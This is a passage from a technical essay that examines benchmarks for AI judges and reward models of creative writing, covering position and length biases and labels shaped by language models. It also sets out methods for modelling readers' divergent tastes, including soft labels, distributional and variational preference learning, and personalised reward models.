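AceMath's failure to recognise a good poem is probably due to its training data, since its developers built it to reward mathematics. That failure is therefore weak evidence about models that output scores in general. Fein and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, because they trained different kinds of model on the same stories. A model that output a score did as well as one that named the better story, and adding written reasoning lowered performance by six points. Reasoning gave the AI judges in *Beyond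 Correctness* no consistent advantage either.

One row in the published results is also probably a copying error. The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B match to the decimal in seven of the eight genres and in the average, and they differ by exactly one point in the remaining genre. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Leaving out one of the two would raise the average of the scoring models only from 52.7% to 53.5%.

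Ying and colleagues also call the models unstable because their accuracy varies widely by genre. AceMath ranged from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on Chinese role-play. But nearly all the published percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests the category has about eleven pairs. AceMath's 18.2% would be two correct answers out of eleven. The percentages for Chinese scriptwriting also fit eleven pairs, and those for role-play fit thirteen.

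With categories this small, a model equally good at every genre would still show a standard deviation of nine or ten points across genres. The published values for Chinese range from 8.2 to 13.2, so chance could account for nearly all of this instability. The English categories are larger, and some of the differences there are probably real. Thirteen of the fourteen AI judges scored below 50% on the English scripts, which suggests that they tended to prefer the scripts that annotators had rejected. But they all judged the same two dozen or so pairs, so a few odd scripts could have put most of them below 50%.

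Models could also use length as a clue. The selection rules excluded pairs with large length differences, but the English winners still average 1,450 words and the losers 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. Reporting how often the longer text wins would show how much of the 81.8% a model could achieve by counting words.

### Judges that change their minds

Newer AI judges have done only slightly better on the same benchmark. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judges on 526 pairs from that benchmark, showing each pair twice with the texts in opposite orders. The judges averaged 57.7% accuracy, and 57.8% when they also received scoring criteria.

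Several judges often preferred whichever text was in a particular position. When a judge picks a different text after the order is swapped, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on those pairs is exactly 50%. We can therefore calculate each judge's accuracy on the pairs where it chose the same text both times.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the choice changed with the order | Accuracy on the other pairs* |
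|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

*Calculated on the assumption that every verdict named one of the two texts.*

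DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 had similar accuracies but different faults. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was often right when it had a stable preference, but it had one for only 38% of the pairs. Kimi-K2.6 had one for nearly all the pairs, but its preferences matched the annotators' little better than chance. Averaging over both orders would help DeepSeek-V4-Flash but do almost nothing for Kimi-K2.6, whose stable preferences differ from people's.

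### When AI judges supply the labels

*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures. Its benchmark has 1,133 sets of four stories, and the model has to find the preferred story in each, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing model, succeeded in 66.3% of the sets, and the paper's own reward model, StoryReward, in 75.0%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with accuracies on pairs. If the other three stories are equally good, the Bradley–Terry model converts 66.3% correct among four to about 86% on pairs, and 75% to 90%. Eight existing reward models averaged 28%, or about 54% on pairs, close to the 52.7% for scoring models on WritingPreferenceBench. The worst chose the preferred story 14.9% of the time, well below chance, so it must have consistently scored the wrong stories higher.

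However, the labels don't come only from readers. Four language models ranked the stories in each set. Where their rankings broadly agreed, Xia and colleagues took the majority verdict and had people verify it. Where they strongly disagreed, people ranked the stories themselves. People may well accept a plausible verdict when checking it, so the labels could retain preferences that are common among language models. GPT-4o's success may partly reflect these preferences, and it also wrote some of the stories.

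About 250 of the sets included one story by a person. Existing reward models were much worse at predicting the preferred story when it was the human one and its rivals were machine-written. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models favour machine-written stories, and suggest this is one reason language models don't learn to write as people do. Whether favouring them is an error depends on the reader. Trained writers strongly preferred human passages to those by ordinary prompted models, but general readers slightly preferred the models' passages.

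StoryReward's training data has the same limitation on a larger scale. It contains about 100,000 pairs, made in four ways:

| How the preferred story was chosen | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|
| More people read it on a Chinese literary website | 6,000 |
| It is a human original, paired with a version that a language model had altered | 30,000 |
| A language model wrote it with the real continuation as a guide, and its rival had no guide | 10,000 |
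| A language model preferred it | the remainder, about 54,000 |

Only the first row, about 6% of the total, records what readers did, and it counts how many people opened a story, not how many liked it. Xia and colleagues checked the assumptions behind the second and third rows on 20 examples each.

They also tested StoryReward against rankings made only by people. Llama 3.1, an older model with 70 billion parameters, wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people ranked the 16, and a senior annotator settled their differences. People ranked StoryReward's top choice below another reward model's in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence that StoryReward learned something about human preferences, although the final rankings don't show how often the first two people disagreed.

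### Do models fail where readers disagree?

Unlike these benchmarks, Infinity-Chat has enough votes per pair to show how a model behaves as readers become more divided. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to collect 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. One such request asks for a metaphor about time. More than half of the open-ended requests in the wider collection ask for creative content.

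Jiang and colleagues correlated average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. For the language models, they used the probability each assigned to a response as the score. They found that the correlations dropped markedly when they included only responses of similar quality, or only responses that divided the annotators. They conclude that models are poorly calibrated where individual tastes differ but overall quality is comparable.

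Part of this drop would occur even if the models were equally good everywhere. Like the agreement coefficients, a correlation falls when the texts are closer in quality. Suppose the correlation in the full set is $r$, and the chosen subset has only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in human ratings. If the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation in the subset is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

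The table applies this to an imaginary model with a correlation of 0.50, using some of Jiang and colleagues' cut-offs and assuming normally distributed ratings.

| Subset | Spread that remains | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 100% | 0.50 |
| Ratings, third-strictest of six cuts (drops under 1% of texts) | 97% | 0.49 |
| Ratings, strictest cut (drops about 18%) | 69% | 0.37 |
| The 95% of pairs with the closest votes | 87% | 0.45 |
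| The 60% of pairs with the closest votes | 46% | 0.26 |

So keeping the closest 60% of pairs would roughly halve the correlation without any change in how well the model judges.

For pairs, selecting by disagreement does almost exactly the same thing as selecting by closeness. Jiang and colleagues measure disagreement as one minus the majority's share of the votes, with ties divided equally. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the votes for the two responses and $n$ is the total, this works out to

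$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{|c_1 - c_2|}{2n}.$$

This measure of disagreement depends only on how close the vote is. The most contested pairs are therefore those with the smallest margins, so selecting them necessarily narrows the range of margins.

Something similar happens to the ratings of single responses. A response with an average of 4.8 out of 5 can't have divided the annotators much, since most of them must have given it a 5. The most contested responses therefore have averages nearer the middle of the scale. Their averages are also less precise, which makes them harder for any model to match. With 25 ratings, the average has a standard error of 0.28 if the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, but 0.10 if half are 4s and half are 5s.

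The fall in correlation is thus weak evidence that models judge contested texts less accurately. A fall at the mildest cut-offs would be stronger evidence, since narrowing the range should have little effect there. Comparing the size of the models' errors, in rating points, on contested and uncontested texts would be better still, because a narrower range doesn't enlarge those errors.

Jiang and colleagues also complain, more specifically, that reward models give different scores to responses that people like equally on average. They could test this by measuring how widely the scores vary among such responses. Even small differences in score matter for training because strong optimisation magnifies them.

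The paper is better known for its claim that different language models write very similar things. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for this. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new responses, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, but they also found many rarer images. They show that responses with different ideas often pass Jiang and colleagues' threshold for similarity just because they answer the same prompt. Their three criticisms concern the models' outputs and possible ways to make them more varied, and don't address the human ratings.

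### A judge that nearly always gives the same answer

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* combined several configurations of Llama and Qwen models into one AI judge, with each configuration rating one story at a time from 1 to 5. On the stories from the seven students' 2024 study of psychological depth, the combined ratings correlated at 0.644 with the average human ratings. That figure is probably a little high, since the combination was chosen using the same stories.

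On the new stories, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while the students gave it 55.2% of their votes.

| Comparison | Students' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the AI judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (longer reasoning) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |

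The gap between the judge's 98.3% and readers' 55.2% doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. If 55% of readers had preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would have chosen that story every time. A verdict records which story the judge scored higher and doesn't measure the share of readers who would agree.

The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence of error. Most of the students' votes went to DeepSeek-V3's stories, but the judge chose DeepSeek-R1's in 19 of 20 pairs. On these pairs, the judge's overall preference matched the human one only 30% of the time. The students' preference was itself uncertain, since the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's share of their votes ran from 27% to 58%.

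This judge picked the reasoning model's story in all but one pair, so it must have matched between 53% and 57% of the students' overall preferences, against a ceiling of about 60%. A rule that always picked the reasoning model's story, regardless of what either story contained, would do about as well. When readers are this divided, accuracy on single votes that comes close to the ceiling does not prove good judgement.

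Across the 120 stories, the judge tended to give higher scores on most qualities to stories with shorter sentences, and the correlation between sentence length and engagement was −0.70. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, which may partly explain why it won every comparison. Sentence length can't be the whole cause, because the two DeepSeek models barely differed in it.

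The students also tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences, and sentence length correlated more strongly with overall preference (−0.59) than any other surface feature the researchers measured. A reward model trained on the students' votes might therefore learn to favour short sentences. The students may have liked short sentences for their own sake, or GPT-5's stories may have been better in other ways. The reward model wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, and a language model trained on its scores could raise them just by shortening its sentences. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking readers to compare versions of the same story with longer and shorter sentences.

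### Preferences that pooling keeps

Pooling votes can cancel out opposite tastes, but it preserves even a slight preference that everyone shares. A preference for familiar wording may be one example. Suppose every reader adds 0.3 points to the more familiar of two otherwise equal stories. The familiar story would win 57% of the votes, and the reward model would learn the full 0.3 points. With optimisation at $\beta = 5$, the strength at which the compromise story became dominant in the earlier example, the language model would write the familiar story about 4.5 times as often as the other.

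It is uncertain whether fiction readers prefer familiar text. Perplexity is one measure of familiarity, and it is low when a language model gives a text's wording a high probability. The reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1, one of the models in the AI judge, but the judge still preferred them, and the students leaned slightly the same way. This is evidence against familiarity as the explanation for this judge's verdicts, though a general preference for familiar text could still exist and be outweighed by some stronger reason to prefer these stories.

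The Reddit pairs suggest that readers may prefer surprising plots but familiar prose. The winning stories often had a surprising twist, while strange word choices and confusing narration were common in the losing stories. A reward model could learn both preferences from the same votes, and would then score familiar prose as better. Agreement coefficients can't reveal a preference that all readers share, because it produces no disagreement.

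## Can a reward model represent the disagreement?

A reward model that gives each story one score can't show that readers are divided about it. Suppose half of all readers value a bleak story at +2 and the other half value it at −2, while everyone values a plainer story at 0. The first half choose the bleak story 88% of the time and the second half choose it 12% of the time, so a model trained on everyone's choices scores the two stories equally, just as it would score two plain stories that every reader liked equally.

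Some newer reward models estimate how widely opinions of a text vary. Others take information about the reader as an input, so a bleak story can score high for one person and low for another. These do very well on simulated readers. In the main test with real people, a model that had seen one past choice by a new reader correctly predicted about 60% of that reader's choices between pairs of plots.

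### Keeping the share of votes

The smallest change is to replace the winner of each pair with the share of votes it received, $p$, known as a soft label. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for the pair is

$$-\big[\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\,\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big].$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. A 3–2 vote therefore trains the model towards a score difference of 0.41, whereas a majority label for the same vote keeps increasing the difference. For the bleak story, $p$ is 0.5, so the best difference is zero.

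Soft labels keep information that majority labels discard, but they give the model no more information than training on every vote separately. With three votes one way and two the other, the summed loss over the separate votes is exactly five times the loss for a soft label of 0.6, so the scores still tend towards the Borda ranking. An even split in the dataset becomes two equal scores in the model. A model that reads both stories and predicts the vote share directly would output 50%, which again could mean that readers have strong opposing preferences or that most are indifferent.

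The share is also expensive to measure. Near an even split, its standard error is 22 percentage points with five votes and still 10 points with 25. At the rate paid to the seven students who compared short stories, 25 votes on one pair would cost about $42.

### A mean and a spread for each text

In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to output two numbers for each text, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. These describe how liking for the text varies across everything the model can't see, including who is voting. The chance that text $y$ beats text $y'$ is

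$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices that annotators made. Ideally, the model would give the bleak story a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and its rival a mean of 0 and almost no spread.

Votes don't record spread, so the model has to infer it from how a story does against rivals of different quality. Take two rivals with means of −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. By the formula, a plain story with a mean of 0 and the same small spread beats the weaker rival 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. The bleak story's figures are 69% and 31%, because some readers choose it even over the stronger rival and others reject it even for the weaker one. If the bleak story only met rivals with the same mean as its own, any spread would fit the votes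 equally well. Doubling all the means and spreads would leave the predictions unchanged, so a spread is meaningful only in comparison with other spreads.

A normal distribution puts most readers near the mean, but the bleak story has no readers there. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a categorical version, which assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values, so it can put half the probability at +2 and half at −2. Its loss adds up the probability of every pair of values in which the winning text has the higher value, counting ties as half.

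To estimate how much of the variation in liking comes from the texts, they use a measure of explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means across texts}}{\text{variance of the means across texts} + \text{average variance within a text}}$$

If the means in a pool of stories had a variance of 1 and every story divided readers as much as the bleak one, which has a variance of 4, $r^2$ would be 0.2. The measure was tested on the same helpfulness and harmlessness votes that were used to test pooling.

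| Votes used in training | $r^2$, mean and spread | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two sets of votes lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the measure detected a known disagreement. But the same helpfulness votes gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other, which makes a single value hard to interpret. $r^2$ also falls when the texts are close in quality, as the intraclass correlation does. The extra output barely improved the predictions. After training on both sets, the model that outputs a mean and a spread matched 68.4% of the helpfulness votes, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary reward model.

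A developer could still use the spread to choose what the model writes. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest optimising a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. The bleak story's tenth percentile is about −2.6, so this would heavily penalise it. Optimising the ninetieth percentile, +2.6, would favour stories that some people love, but either policy gives all readers the same story.

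The spread also mixes differences in taste with noisy judgement, which Siththaranjan and colleagues include among the hidden influences it covers. Single anonymous votes would give the bleak story the same mean and spread whether readers disagreed with each other or each reader was torn, so telling the two cases apart requires repeated or identified votes.

Keeping a separate spread for each text also leaves out whether the same readers like different texts. If the bleak story and a second story each divide readers evenly, a magazine that prints both might please the same half of its readers twice or please everyone once, and the editor can't tell which from the two spreads. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and proposes storing a set of complete reward functions. One function might score the bleak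 story at +2 and another at −2, and each would also score the second story, so the set would show whether the same readers like both.

Their method finds these functions without knowing who voted. It starts with many random candidates and goes through the recorded preferences in a random order, keeping only the candidates that rank each pair correctly. If no candidate ranks a pair correctly, all of them survive that step. The last one left goes into a new pool. After many such rounds, each in a new order, the method makes small random changes to the pool and begins again. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the ideal solution for each group of like-minded annotators is among those this kind of search should look for, but the proof assumes votes without noise. A real reader's careless vote could look like the opinion of another group.

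### Inferring a reader's taste from past choices

To predict what one person will choose, a model needs information about that person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarise each annotator in a short list of numbers, $z$, and make the reward depend on it:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)$$

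Nobody fills in $z$ by hand. An encoder, trained together with the reward model, infers it from a few of the annotator's earlier choices. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick an annotator, a few pairs she has already judged, and one more of her pairs to predict.
2. Convert each text and its prompt into a vector with a pretrained language model.
3. Combine the vectors for her earlier choices into a probability distribution over $z$, and draw a value from it.
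4. Score both texts in the remaining pair with that value of $z$.
5. Adjust the encoder and the reward model to make her actual choice more probable.

The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \text{history})}\big[\log P(\text{her choice} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{history}) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The second term penalizes moving the annotator's distribution, $q$, far from a general starting distribution, $p(z)$, so the model stays near its default when it has little evidence about a reader. For the bleak story, a reader who has chosen similar stories should get a score near +2, and one who has rejected them should get a score near −2. For a reader with no history, the predictions average to 50%.

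Comparisons don't show whether two points on one reader's scale mean as much as two points on another's. In experiments with simulated robots, Poddar and colleagues therefore tried replacing raw scores with a separate Borda score for each person. They then trained the robot's behaviour to depend on $z$ too. A language model trained to depend on $z$ in the same way could write bleak stories for the people who want them without giving them to everybody.

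The training set is ordinary preference data plus a record of which labels came from the same annotator. A new user answers two to eight questions. For the tests on text, Poddar and colleagues simulated users from existing ratings of chatbot replies. With two types of user, one who always chose the more helpful reply and one who always chose the more honest, the model matched 74.8% of choices and a pooled model matched 49.8%. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

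These gains come from unusually favourable data. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two types of user, this left only pairs on which the types disagreed, so a pooled model could hardly beat 50% accuracy. If only a fifth of all pairs divided readers this way, and both models did equally well on the rest, the 25-point lead would shrink to five points. The users were also simulated, so moods and misread questions didn't affect their answers.

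### Asking readers what they want

A reader can also say what she likes. The customisable reward models of Jia and colleagues take written criteria as an additional input, such as a preference for "a creative and inspiring narrative tone", and need no past votes from the reader. Such a model should choose the bleak story if she says she likes sad endings, and the rival story if she says she wants consolation.

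Their four-billion-parameter version chose the right response in about 95% of cases, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1. Seven ordinary reward models, which saw no criteria, matched only 60% to 69% of users' real votes on the same kind of request. But the criteria came from GPT-4o, not from users. GPT-4o read both responses and guessed why someone might prefer each one. The 95% therefore measures how well a model can match a description to the response it was based on. A real reader would state her criteria before seeing the stories, and those criteria might have nothing to do with how the stories differ.

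Jia and colleagues tried to simulate this problem by removing some of the criteria, adding irrelevant ones, or swapping in ones that favoured the other response. Accuracy stayed above 90%, but most of the original criteria remained, so the test still didn't show whether people's stated preferences predict their choices. Readers may not know why they like a story, or may describe a taste they wish they had.

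The best version also reads both responses at once and outputs a probability, so it can't score a single story on its own. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model to score each response separately, average accuracy fell to 71%. They suggest that a criterion like "detailed" makes sense only as a comparison.

### Tests with stories and plots

*Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) introduced PerSE, a version of the language model Llama 2 that uses a few of a real reader's past reviews to predict their opinion of a new plot. None of the readers in the test had contributed to the training data.

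One part of the test used reviews from the film website IMDb, with scores from 1 to 10. The researchers changed the names in the plot summaries and shortened them, because language models may have memorised what people said about well-known films. With three past reviews per reader, the predictions correlated with the readers' scores as follows:

| Predictor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The reader's average score in the three reviews | 0.301 |
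| Matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending products | 0.308 |
| GPT-4, prompted with the reviews | 0.315 |
| PerSE, 13 billion parameters | 0.345 |

Predicting that a reader will give their average score works nearly as well as the other methods, though it uses no information about the new plot. Much of the useful information in past reviews must be about how generous the reader is, which doesn't help predict which of two stories they would choose. The reviewers were also scoring whole films, including the acting and direction, which plot summaries leave out.

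PerSE does better than GPT-4 on average, but not on every prediction. One reader had given 10 to a creepy British thriller and 7 to an anthology film, and then gave 6 to a film about a crooked financier. For that last film, GPT-4 predicted 6 and PerSE predicted 8.

The other part of the test is closer to a reward model's usual task. Annotators had compared two plots that a program wrote from the same premise, and the dataset recorded which of 403 people made each comparison. Given one past comparison by a new annotator, PerSE predicted which plot that person would call more interesting, more surprising or better in three other respects. It was right 60.2% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for GPT-4. The results include no model trained on the same votes without the annotator's history, so they don't show how much that history helped. Part of the seven-point lead may come from learning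 what annotators liked in general. The test also had only 15 to 18 new annotators for each question.

The larger version of PerSE kept getting better at predicting film scores as the number of a reader's past reviews rose from one to five, while most of the other predictors got worse after four. It also worked on Amazon book reviews without further training, with a correlation of 0.217. Using a reader's past average as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.146, so how harshly each reader scores can't alone explain the result.

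Several later projects build a profile to stand in for the reader. *PREFINE* (2025) summarises someone's past story evaluations and has a language model play that person as a critic, whose comments guide revisions. *StoryLens* (2026) trains a reward model on profiles of what readers want, partly because preference labels for long stories are expensive. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), language models compare stories in assigned roles, including a literary magazine's fiction editor who values restraint and counts melodrama against a story. The models are instructed to apply their role's criteria consistently, so this editor's judgments have little of the noise that makes people hard to predict. Human readers of the bleak story could be much harder to sort into admirers and detractors.

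Broader benchmarks leave the same gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives reward models a user's past posts, but it tests them on answers to questions, and language models wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that existing reward models that output a score do poorly on personal preferences, and one of them reached between 64% and 69% on three of the paper's tests. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) separates requests where taste can matter, such as one that yields two short stories with distinct tones, from requests where it can't, such as a translation.

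### What anonymous votes hide

Companies that collect preferences could use their own data to measure the gain from personalisation if they recorded who voted. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) complains that research on "preference learning" predicts mass popularity and tends to dismiss differences between people as noise. In *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Gwern reports that neither the developer of a major image generator nor a senior person at a language-model company had any idea how well a model could possibly do without personalisation. Gwern adds that many datasets seem to discard the raters' identities as unnecessary.

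Two private conversations are weak evidence about an industry. The work on personalised models also shows that some researchers ask the question. His main point still holds, because no analysis can recover individual tastes from anonymous single votes.

The size of the possible gain follows from how often each reader would choose a given story. If reader $j$ picks it with probability $p_j$, and the average over readers is $\bar p$, then

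$$\text{largest possible gain} = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\max(p_j,\,1-p_j)\big] - \max(\bar p,\,1-\bar p).$$

For the bleak story, this is 88% minus 50%, or 38 points. If every reader were torn, it would be zero. The agreement figures for abstract paintings give a rough idea of what is possible with real people. Under the earlier bounds on accuracy, the best predictor for paintings would be right 56% to 67% of the time without knowing the person, and 76% to 86% of the time with perfect knowledge of their taste. There are no corresponding figures for stories.

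### Too few votes, passing moods, cost and privacy

Most readers will supply only a few votes, and how much this limits a reward model depends on how strong their tastes are. For example, a model might have a reader's votes only on bleak stories and predict that she will keep choosing as she mostly has.

| Past votes | Accuracy if she follows her taste 88% of the time | Accuracy if she follows it 60% of the time |
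|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 52% |
| 3 | 85% | 53% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 25 | 88% | 57% |

Three votes are enough to reveal a strong taste, but 25 aren't enough to identify a weak one. Real voting histories are less helpful because the votes would concern many different features. Borrowing information from similar readers, as Poddar and colleagues do, reduces the problem. They also had the model choose the questions that would be most informative about the user, which gave the same performance with half as many questions in a simulated task.

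A model that learns from a handful of answers may learn the reader's mood as well as their taste. PerSE assumes that a person's preferences stay the same across their reviews, and acknowledges that real preferences may change. The penalty in variational preference learning limits how much the model infers from a few inconsistent votes, but it can't help if a bad mood shifts every answer in the same direction, because the answers then look consistent. Testing the model on the same reader's votes from a different day would reveal the problem.

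Keeping paid annotators' identities is easy, since it only adds one column to a dataset. Asking each new user for votes is harder because it takes up their time. At the seven students' pace, voting on eight pairs of short stories would take between 14 and 56 minutes, and few people would do that before asking a chatbot for a story. Written criteria don't require these votes, and a service could also learn from choices people make anyway, such as which of two drafts they keep.

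Privacy is harder to protect, because a long record of which stories someone loves or hates may reveal their politics, sexuality or state of mind. Jia and colleagues mention privacy as one reason not to ask every user for hundreds of comparisons. Training requires only that votes from the same person share a code, which need not be linked to a name. A distinctive history can still identify the person, though. Criteria that a reader types for a single request don't have to be stored.

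A reward model may not need to represent disagreement if the aim is only to stop a model from writing badly. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that people widely agree on what separates good prose from dreadful prose, and that only the finer details of taste vary. Hönekopp's ratings of faces show a similar pattern. Where the faces differed greatly in average appeal, personal taste made up 35% of the stable variation in liking, so an accurate average rating would correlate with one person's stable liking at $\sqrt{1-0.35} = 0.81$. Among faces of similar appeal, personal taste made up 84%, and the correlation would be only 0.40. If the same holds for stories, a pooled score can reliably reject the worst drafts but is poor at choosing among the rest.

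Gwern replies that developers use the score for much more than rejecting bad drafts, since they optimise for outputs that might be one in 10,000. If a reader's liking for stories is normally distributed, her favourite of 10,000 closely matched stories would be about 3.9 standard deviations above her average. The story chosen by a perfect pooled score would be about 1.5 standard deviations above her average. With only two stories, the figures are 0.56 and 0.23, so she loses more by relying on the pooled score as selection gets stronger.
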